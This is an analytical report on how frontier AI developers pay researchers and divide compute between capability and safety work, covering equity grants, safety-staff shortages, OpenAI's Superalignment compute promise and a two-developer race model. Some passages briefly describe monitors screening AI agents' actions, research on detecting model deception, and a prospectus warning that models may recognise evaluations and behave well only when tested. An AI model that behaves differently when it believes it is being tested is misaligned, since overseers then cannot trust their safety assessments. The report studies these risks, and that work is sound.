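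Vesting affects the researcher more than dilution does. By May 2026 the researcher had worked eight months of the 48-month vesting period and earned a sixth of the shares. Leaving then would have meant giving up the other five-sixths, which were worth $3.48 million, compared with $833,000 at the original price. A rival would probably have to compensate the researcher for that loss, so a rising valuation makes a developer's staff more expensive to poach.

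These grants dilute other shareholders. After June 2026, Anthropic's board approved about 91 million RSUs worth $5.8 billion, or roughly 0.5% of the company. At the September 2025 share price, grants worth the same amount would have required 411 million shares.

High valuations let large developers offer share grants that small companies can't match. A developer worth $1.5 trillion that gives 100 researchers $5 million each in shares gives up 0.03% of its equity, while a start-up worth $5 billion would give up 10% to make the same grants. Start-ups also have less cash for salaries. Fortune (2026) names this as one likely reason why new AI labs such as Thinking Machines Lab have trouble keeping staff.

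A very high valuation leaves later hires with less to gain, which is a drawback for recruiting. Ignoring dilution, someone who joined Anthropic at a $1.5 trillion valuation would need it to reach $7.9 trillion to match the percentage gain that the researcher in the example saw in eight months.

### What developers pay

OpenAI's equity pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 staff. The Wall Street Journal compared this with 18 other large technology companies in the year before each went public. After adjusting for inflation, OpenAI's average was 34 times theirs and seven times what Google reported for 2003, according to Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. OpenAI's equity pay was projected to equal 46% of its revenue for the year, compared with 6% at a typical technology company about to go public.

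The same bill looks small next to OpenAI's valuation. Four thousand employees at $1.5 million each cost $6 billion, or 1.2% of the $500 billion valuation at which staff sold shares that October. OpenAI could afford to pay so much because investors had already priced in revenue it had yet to earn.

Averages also hide large differences in pay between employees, with the biggest packages going to researchers who work on frontier models. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid about £2.32 million per employee in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, and nearly two-thirds of it was equity, according to company accounts reported in Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). The subsidiary averaged only 110 staff and runs OpenAI's largest research centre outside the United States.

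Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of its revenue. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts this at $106,920 per employee per month. The $1.7 billion leaves out most of the cost of recent share grants, because Anthropic's RSUs depended on an IPO and the company could record no expense for them until it listed. At the end of June it still expected to record $23.7 billion for them over the following years, or more than $4 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Its reported staff costs will therefore jump after the IPO, even if pay doesn't rise.

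Meta caused much of the increase in pay. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set out to hire senior researchers away from other developers. Some of his offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few reached $1 billion, according to Jacobs. More than 20 OpenAI employees accepted, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in August with one-off bonuses, some worth millions. Anthropic publicly refused to match Meta's offers.

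Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making large offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the number combined several kinds of pay.

Huxiu's article argues that developers base such offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the same person. Suppose a researcher could save either of two developers $100 million in compute, and each would lose $50 million in sales if the researcher worked for the other. Each developer should then be willing to pay up to $150 million, although the researcher saves only $100 million. Competition can push pay above what a researcher adds to either company, and the developer could have spent the difference on something else, including safety work.

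### Does the money keep researchers?

High pay often doesn't keep researchers from leaving. Andrew Tulloch joined Meta on a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion but decided to leave within a year, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*. Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, along with part of his start-up's team. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google for Anthropic, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports.

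The best recent data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, published its count of how many people each developer hired for every one who left:

| Developer | Period | Hires per departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
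| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

These ratios depend on how many people a developer hires as well as how many leave, so they are a poor measure of loyalty. If two developers each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, both have kept 90% of their staff. But if one hires 300 people and the other 2,200, their ratios are 3 and 22. Much of Anthropic's lead reflects its growth, since its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, against 27% at DeepMind. The fall in DeepMind's ratio is more informative because it compares one company with itself.

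Another firm, People in AI, analysed LinkedIn profiles and found a worse result for Meta, according to Huxiu. In the year to August 2026, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, about 19% of its research scientists. People in AI covered a later period than Zeki and a narrower group of jobs, which may explain the gap. Both firms rely on what people publish about themselves, so small differences between developers mean little.

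Of the researchers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's count, most went to its closest rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former employees told Nolan that rivals' cash offers and the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic shares before a listing had drawn people away. They also described low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Some had joined to do open-ended science but ended up building products.

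Other researchers care about compute, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to follow their own technical ideas, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A source told Axios that Dario Amodei worries about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than its mission. Employees who joined for the shares may be less willing to accept a delay for safety work that lowers the share price.

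### How many safety researchers are there, and what do they earn?

Far fewer people work on safety than on making models more capable. Rough estimates for 2025 put about 600 people worldwide in full-time technical safety research and another 500 in related fields such as policy and governance. These estimates are based largely on staff lists and published research, and they leave out people who spend part of their time on safety. The true figures could be 50% higher, or even double. Even if doubled, the number of technical safety researchers would be small compared with the 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki's count.

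Technical safety research is also growing more slowly than the leading developers. The number of researchers in the field has grown by about 21% a year, while OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's total headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026. That means it added around 3,300 people, more than five times the estimated number of technical safety researchers worldwide.

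Developers don't publish separate pay figures for safety researchers. In 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to work on risks from its models, offering $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The average employee of OpenAI's British subsidiary received about £794,000, or roughly $1 million, in wages alone that year. Senior safety staff may therefore earn less than leading capability researchers, but one advertisement is thin evidence, especially since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much equity came with the job.

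A developer's safety researchers hold the same shares as their colleagues, so many have probably become rich too. The largest offers still go to people who build models. This is consistent with the bidding example, because a developer loses far more sales when someone who improves its models leaves for a rival than when someone who studies how models deceive users does.

### What happens to researchers outside the developers?

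Universities, nonprofits and government institutes can't offer shares that might quintuple in value. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, Nature, 2026) cites a model of which academics move to industry, based on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move the following year than ten-year veterans with average citation counts. This ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show what fraction of either group left. The model also covers AI research in general rather than safety. But it suggests that universities lose the people who would otherwise lead their research groups in ten years.

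Some researchers will accept lower pay for more freedom. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. That discount is far too small to close the pay gap. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a developer and would take 20% less for the right to publish would still want $800,000.

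The shortage is worst among senior researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Many technical organisations had promising junior candidates, and sometimes the money to hire them, but not enough experienced researchers to supervise them. If each senior researcher at a nonprofit can supervise four juniors, a developer that hires one senior researcher away leaves four juniors without a supervisor.

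New people keep entering the field. The MATS programme alone has trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. That is roughly 90 people a year, a large addition to a field of 600. But learning to set a research agenda takes years of experience beyond a three-month fellowship, and money can't shorten that time.

A safety researcher who moves to a developer can study models before release and run experiments that a university could not afford. According to MATS Research, the work of building safeguards into products can't be studied outside frontier developers. Engineers need access to the developer's own systems to make a model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions or writing code. A method developed inside the company also has a better chance of reaching users.

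In return, researchers give up some independence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some of them. Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products. The company said it remained committed to publishing. But rules like these affect safety research more than most other fields, because finding weaknesses in products is a large part of the job.

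Whether such a move helps overall depends mainly on what the researcher did before. If a developer persuades an academic who was improving image recognition to work on safety, the world gains a safety researcher without losing an independent one. If it hires the head of a nonprofit team that tests developers' models, it may improve its own tests, but it removes a person who could have told the public if those tests were inadequate. The developer can replace that person more easily than the nonprofit can. Because so few senior researchers work outside the companies, the loss in cases like this probably outweighs the gain.

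Some experts take positions in between. In 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He remained critical, at least at first, warning on his appointment that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on course to protect people adequately against losing control of advanced AI.

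### Does equity keep researchers quiet?

A researcher who owns shares loses money if a public warning lowers the share price, but usually not much. The researcher in the earlier example held shares worth $4.18 million in May 2026. A warning that took 1% off Anthropic's valuation would have cost them $42,000. Being fired for the warning would have cost them $3.48 million in unvested shares. The risk of being fired is therefore a much stronger reason to keep quiet than the risk of a lower share price.

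OpenAI once extended this threat to shares that employees had already earned. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the agreement not to criticise it. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

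The agreements could work without OpenAI taking anyone's shares, because someone with most of their savings in OpenAI equity had good reason to sign and say nothing. The public could not know how many had done so. Withdrawing the agreements protected people who had left, but did less for current employees. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Those still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

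Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and spoke out before OpenAI withdrew the agreements. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get compute, although OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by 2023. Less than two weeks later, he joined Anthropic to do similar work.

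Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. In a post that more than 115 million people had viewed within a day or so, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still has a financial interest in the industry because he holds OpenAI equity.

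Giving up that money makes Coxon's sincerity easier to believe, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would do so under pressure. He worked on pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and was not a safety researcher.

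Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. If that is true, equity could be one cause, but people also soften their language to sound credible or to avoid embarrassing colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did not soften his when he replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

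Other researchers have waited until they were leaving to voice their concerns. CNN Business' *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) reports two such warnings from February 2026. The former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team warned that the world was in peril, and an OpenAI researcher warned that the technology could manipulate its users. Mills notes that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years, presumably long enough for their shares to vest. Equity may therefore delay warnings more often than it prevents them. A researcher who has already sold $30 million of shares has the financial security to speak freely, but the warning may come perhaps two years after it would have been most useful.

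The rules Anthropic adopted for its IPO may make staff better informed. Employees who must schedule their share sales in advance can't sell quickly on bad news, so managers have less reason to hide it from them. A wealth adviser to Anthropic employees made this point about financial information, but it could apply equally to news of a failed safety test.

### Can safety researchers use their bargaining power?

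Competition for talent also lets safety researchers put pressure on their employers. If rivals want to hire them, they can threaten to leave when a developer ignores their advice or cuts their compute. If they left, the developer would lose their knowledge and might find it harder to recruit others. Leike's quick move to Anthropic suggests that the threat can be credible. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some leading engineers, so a reputation for safety may help a developer recruit capability researchers too.

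As valuations rise, researchers must give up more money to carry out a threat to leave. A safety researcher with $3.5 million in unvested shares needs either a rival willing to replace the shares or enough conviction to forfeit them. A developer may also decide to accept the departure. After Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI, the company dissolved their team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike strengthened safety research at Anthropic when he moved there, but his departure did not obviously strengthen it at OpenAI.

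Anthropic's staff also have some formal power through special shares that let them vote on certain matters. These shares are allotted mostly according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. As thezvi reads the prospectus, employees and founders together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. That helps employees who agree with the founders but would do little for a safety team in dispute with them.

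Moving to a rival also helps only if the rival behaves better. A researcher who thinks OpenAI neglects safety can join Anthropic, as Leike did, and developers that want such people have a reason to treat them well. Coxon had worked at both companies and concluded that neither was acting responsibly. He called instead for agreements between developers to slow down, or a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances. Researchers can't slow all developers at once by changing employers.

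Automation may soon weaken researchers' bargaining position further. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code by September 2026, and the company was increasingly using it to automate evaluations and safety audits. Some researchers told Axios they expect their expertise to command a premium for only a limited time. Senior researchers may keep their bargaining power longest because organisations expect to need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people who can judge which experiments are worth running, according to MATS Research.

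## How much do frontier developers spend on safety?

In the week of 13–20 July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work. The share was about 12% for research done by AI agents. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026.

The 6% is a share of the compute that Anthropic uses for AI research and development, which excludes serving customers. Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The 6% probably excludes the filters that check customers' requests for misuse, because those run while a model is serving customers.

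Anthropic gave no sum in dollars. If the July week was typical, 6% of the $5.93 billion of compute that Tom's Hardware attributes to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 comes to about $356 million, or nearly $2 million a day. The same sum looks smaller against larger totals:

| Total, first half of 2026 | Amount | Estimated safety compute as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
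| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All compute | $8.95 billion | 4.0% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |

The estimate covers chips only, and safety researchers' pay would add to it.

### What does the 12% measure?

Some news reports misread the second figure. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went towards safety monitoring. But Anthropic measured a share of its research compute, which is only part of its computing resources, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work. The two numbers are also separate measurements, not a range. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* correctly reports 6% for all AI research and 12% for the part that AI drives.

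Agents probably direct well under half of Anthropic's research compute, because safety work takes 12% of the compute they direct but only 6% of the total. If agents directed half, their safety work alone would account for the full 6%, leaving none for safety research that people direct. If they directed 25 of every 100 units, their safety work would take 3 units, and the other 3 units of safety work would come from the 75 that people direct, a share of 4%.

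The agents' higher share does not necessarily mean that Anthropic gives them more safety work than it gives people. The largest training runs use enormous amounts of compute, and safety research usually needs much less, as Infobae notes. If people still direct most of those runs, the runs would lower the safety share of everything outside the agents' work. The 12% might then be the better guide to how Anthropic divides its ordinary experiments between safety and other work.

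### Why Anthropic calls its figures conservative

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted all of a project's compute as capability work when the project advanced safety and capability equally. If 6 of every 100 units of compute went to safety and another 10 went to such mixed projects, splitting the mixed compute evenly would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. The rule makes little difference if Anthropic does very little mixed work.

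Compute figures also leave out much of the work that people do without it. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception might use less compute than a colleague's training experiment does in an hour.

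Data from a single week can't show a trend and may not be typical. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute a week and capability research uses 94. If a big training run then doubles capability research to 188 units, the safety share drops from 6% to 3.1%, even though safety researchers still have the same amount of compute. A quiet week between training runs would raise the share and make the developer appear to devote more of its compute to safety than it usually does.

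Anthropic also chose the week and did the counting itself. It plans to publish its measurements regularly and let independent evaluators inside the company monitor them, which would deal with much of this problem. It expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

Wang and Soni, who reviewed the draft of Anthropic's prospectus for Reuters, found no figure for spending on safety research, although the risk factors filled roughly 80 of the draft's 261 main pages. Anthropic told investors that returns on its safety investments were unclear and warned that it had to divide limited funds between compute, talent and safety.

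Anthropic has ample cash, but chips are scarcer, and a chip that runs a safety experiment could be serving customers instead. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $6.84 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, the estimated $356 million of safety compute could have brought in about $2.4 billion. This probably overstates the lost revenue, since the next customer may pay less than the average one. Still, lost revenue is a better measure of what safety compute costs Anthropic than the bill for the chips.

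### Can other developers' figures be compared?

OpenAI has published a good deal about its research. Its main disclosure of November 2026 was its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomed the release and noted that it put OpenAI at a real disadvantage, because rivals can now see more clearly where it stands. The scores help outsiders follow how capable OpenAI's models are becoming after pretraining, but they don't show how the company divides its compute between capability and safety. In September OpenAI also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, from which the public would learn about failures but little about budgets.

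Anthropic wants other developers to publish measurements like its own, but acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for producing them. Any safety share published by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would therefore be hard to compare with Anthropic's 6%. Google and Meta would also have to decide whether the total includes the chips they use for other products. Meta's safety share would look tiny if the total included those chips, but could be several times larger if it covered only the training of its Muse models, even if Meta ran no more safety experiments.

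### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), it announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

OpenAI could have counted other teams' compute toward this commitment, though later accounts often describe it as a promise to the Superalignment team. In the announcement, OpenAI called that team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

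Ten months later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it could not pursue its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

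Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost Sutskever, the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

OpenAI also never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant a fifth of the July 2023 compute in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The fixed starting date matters even more than this ambiguity. OpenAI's compute later grew about fourfold a year, so a promise based on what it had in July 2023 would soon have become a small part of the total:

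| | OpenAI's total compute (July 2023 = 100) | 20 units a year, as a share of the total | 5 units a year, as a share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| July 2025 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 0.3% |

Even on the more generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while devoting little more than 1% of its compute to the problem two years later. The compute it had "secured" in July 2023 may have included chips still on order, which would make the promise somewhat larger than the table suggests.

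The team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, often on its oldest hardware, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. That piece summarizes a later investigation of Altman by Farrow and Marantz for The New Yorker, which is also discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

That is a tenth of the promise or less if both percentages refer to the same total. But if OpenAI's compute was growing fourfold a year, it had roughly tripled between July 2023 and May 2024, when the team broke up. One or two per cent of the larger total would have been 3% to 6% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI was arguably nearly on schedule if the promise meant 5% a year, but had delivered less than a third if it meant 20% a year.

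OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for more compute while it still had a public promise to keep. That is harder to excuse than a low share of compute alone, which might only mean that a team has asked for little, since safety research often needs less compute than capability research.

After OpenAI dispersed the remaining 25 or so members of its Superalignment team, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of controlling future ones. Testing can catch dangerous behaviour before a release, and its results are easier to act on. But Superalignment was set up to work on systems that nobody could yet test. Kahn mentions no compute target in describing the new approach.

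### Which work counts as safety?

The share of a developer's spending that counts as safety depends heavily on how the developer labels its projects. In November 2026 two pairs of researchers proposed rules for labeling them. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute companies use to improve capabilities, so they need a definition of capabilities work that a company can't evade by renaming its projects.

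Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather label harmless work as capability research than overlook something that speeds up AI, but they exempt what they call narrow safety and narrow product development. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then a company that had reached its limit on such work could not use its remaining compute to make its models safer.

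Four projects show how this approach differs from Anthropic's:

| Project | Westover and Sheffield's approach | Anthropic's approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing better training data so that the next model writes better code | Capability | Capability |
| Testing a finished model to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon | Narrow safety | Safety |
| Training a coding agent to stay within its permissions | Probably capability | Safety, if that is the main benefit |
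| Building a spreadsheet tool around an existing model | Narrow product development | Probably outside AI research |

The training data and the weapons test are easy to classify, but the coding agent is harder because its training makes it both safer and easier to sell, and may also teach it to follow other kinds of instruction. Under Westover and Sheffield's cautious approach, the project would count as capability work. According to The Business Times, Anthropic moved mixed work to capability when the safety and capability benefits were equal, so a project that mainly improved safety could have stayed within the 6%.

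Anthropic's figure is therefore lower than it would be under a method that splits mixed projects evenly, but it may be higher than it would be under Westover and Sheffield's. Each rule suits its purpose. A regulator trying to slow AI down should worry about capability research disguised as safety work. Someone who wants to know whether a developer is taking precautions would also want to count work on making an agent respect its permissions.

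Compute that isn't used for capability research doesn't automatically go to safety. In one illustration from Dean and Larsen's spreadsheet tool, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66% of a developer's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. A developer could therefore meet a limit on capability research just by selling more.

Dean and Larsen also give an example of how a developer might report its compute before any slowdown. In their invented company, 64% goes to capability research, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse, and 21% to customers, including 2% whose results feed back into training. The remaining 7% is idle. If all the other research is safety research, this one allocation yields several safety shares:

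| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |

A developer could quote 8% while a critic quoted 4%, and both would be right.

A developer's safety share also depends on whether it is measured by staff or by money. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each, 100 of whom work on safety, and spends $10 billion on research compute, 6% of which goes to safety. Safety then accounts for 10% of its research staff, 6% of its research compute and 6.4% of its research spending ($700 million of $11 billion). Hiring 100 more safety researchers would double their number but raise safety's share of spending only to about 7.2%, because compute costs the developer ten times as much as researchers. If safety compute didn't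 increase too, each safety researcher would have half as much to work with.

### Share against amount

Suppose that a developer's research compute quadruples while its safety share falls from 6% to 3%:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research compute | 100 | 400 | 4 times |
| Safety share | 6% | 3% | Half |
| Safety compute | 6 | 12 | 2 times |
| Capability compute | 94 | 388 | 4.1 times |
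| Capability compute per unit of safety compute | 15.7 | 32.3 | 2.1 times |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety research, even though a critic could reply that it had halved its commitment to safety. Whether the public is safer depends on the risk in question.

For some risks, the amount a developer spends on safety matters most. Checking whether a finished model can help someone make a biological weapon takes a certain number of experts, experiments and weeks, regardless of how much the developer spent on training. A developer that can afford twice as many tests will miss less. The amount also matters most for protecting a model's weights from theft and for studying why an existing model sometimes gives deceptive answers. A method that works can protect every later model at little extra cost, unless the models change so much that the method stops working.

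Other safety work has to grow with the activity it protects. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint, and a monitor screened each action before it went ahead. If a developer ran four times as many agents but only doubled the compute for its monitors, each action would get half as much monitoring compute. Human review is a tighter limit. A second system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. At the same rate, four times as many agents would produce about 200 cases a week for human review, and the company would need more reviewers or faster reviews.

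The ratio matters most when safety research has to finish before a dangerous capability arrives. Suppose researchers need 24 units of safety compute to find a reliable way of detecting deception, and models will learn to fool their testers after another 376 units of capability compute. At the original monthly rates of 6 and 94 units, both take four months, so the researchers finish just in time. Doubling safety compute to 12 units a month cuts the research to two months, but with capability compute at 388 units a month, models can fool their testers in slightly less than one month, so the detection method arrives about a month too late.

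In real research, doubling compute rarely doubles the rate of discovery. But the example shows why a bigger safety budget isn't enough by itself. In the example, a developer that paused capability research for five weeks would be better off than one that only doubled its safety compute, and the pause would need no extra chips.

### What can more money buy?

Some safety research now turns compute into results with little human help. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents powered by Claude worked on the open alignment problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied the same problem in 2023. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can study that situation now by using a weak model in place of the people.

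Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak supervisor answered 60% of questions correctly and the strong model trained on correct answers reached 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have closed half of the gap.

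The agents worked in parallel. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, shared their findings with one another and tried again.

| | Two human researchers | Claude-powered agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | About a week | 800 hours in total |
| Share of the gap recovered | About 23% | 97% |
| Reported compute cost | – | About $18,000 |

In the example with limits of 60% and 80%, the people would have raised the strong model's score to 64.6% and the agents would have raised it to 79.4%. The agents had the advantage of roughly ten times as many working hours, but those hours cost only about $22.50 each. At Anthropic's average staff cost of about $107,000 a month, two employees cost about $49,000 for a week, excluding the cost of their experiments.

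The result did not transfer cleanly to the full-sized models that Anthropic sells, which are the ones that need supervising. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can search for solutions to a well-defined safety problem, but much weaker evidence that they can solve the problems that matter most in practice.

At $18,000 each, the estimated $356 million that Anthropic spent on safety compute in half a year would have paid for nearly 20,000 such studies, but no one has that many alignment problems with clear scoring rules. It is easy to score a model's answers against a list of correct ones, but much harder to score whether it would behave well when it thought nobody was watching. A developer working on problems like that needs senior researchers who can turn a vague worry into an experiment and recognise when a good score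 means nothing. Those researchers are already in short supply.

Agents may take over some of this work too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. The test favoured Claude because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, but the rise still suggests that Claude's judgement is improving.

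The same agents also speed up capability research, where success is often easier to measure. With each new model, Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. If agents double the output of safety researchers and quadruple that of everyone else, safety falls behind even when its share of compute stays the same. The 12% figure gives some reason to hope that agents do relatively more safety work, but it comes from only one week.

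Money is most useful where small experiments are no longer informative. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and finding out why would cost far more than $18,000 because it requires experiments on large models. A developer that wanted to spend more on safety could start by repeating promising small studies at full scale and giving safety teams the kind of extra compute that OpenAI refused its Superalignment team.

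Running more tests of the usual kind may add less information about a model's safety. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that models may be aware of the company's attempts to evaluate them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, repeating the test will mostly produce more good results. Researchers would first have to find out how the model recognises the test, or rely on interpretability instead.

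## Why might competition lower safety spending even when money is plentiful?

A developer with more cash than it can use still has to divide its chips and researchers between speed and safety. Using them for speed improves its chance of beating its rivals, while using them to prevent a catastrophe protects those rivals as much as the developer itself. So even a rich developer may prefer speed. A small model with invented numbers makes this argument exact.

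### A model with two developers

Two developers each have a budget B. Developer 1 spends x₁ on speed and the rest, B − x₁, on safety. Developer 2 spends x₂ on speed and B − x₂ on safety. The winner of the race gets a prize V. The model also assumes that:

- developer 1 wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), its share of all spending on speed;
- the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2B, the share of the combined budgets that goes to safety;
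- in a catastrophe nobody gets the prize, and each developer loses a further D.

Developer 1's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the chance of winning times V, minus the chance of catastrophe times D. Multiplied out, this becomes:

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − V·x₁/2B − D·(x₁ + x₂)/2B

An extra dollar on speed raises the first term by V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². It also costs the developer (V + D)/2B through the other two terms, because a catastrophe is now more likely. Developer 1 keeps adding speed until the gain equals the cost. Developer 2 faces the same choice, so both end up spending the same amount, x, and the gain simplifies to V/4x:

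V/4x = (V + D)/2B, so x = (B/2) · V/(V + D)

If the prize equals the further loss (V = D), each developer spends 25% of its budget on speed, and the chance of catastrophe is also 25%. If the prize is nine times the loss (V = 9D), both figures are 45%.

Doubling both budgets leaves these percentages unchanged. Each developer does twice as much safety work, but both also move twice as fast. A larger prize, however, raises the share spent on speed. Valuations are roughly what investors think the prize is worth. If the prize starts equal to D and grows fivefold, as OpenAI's valuation did, speed's share in the model rises from 25% to 42%. It would stay at 25% only if D also grew fivefold.

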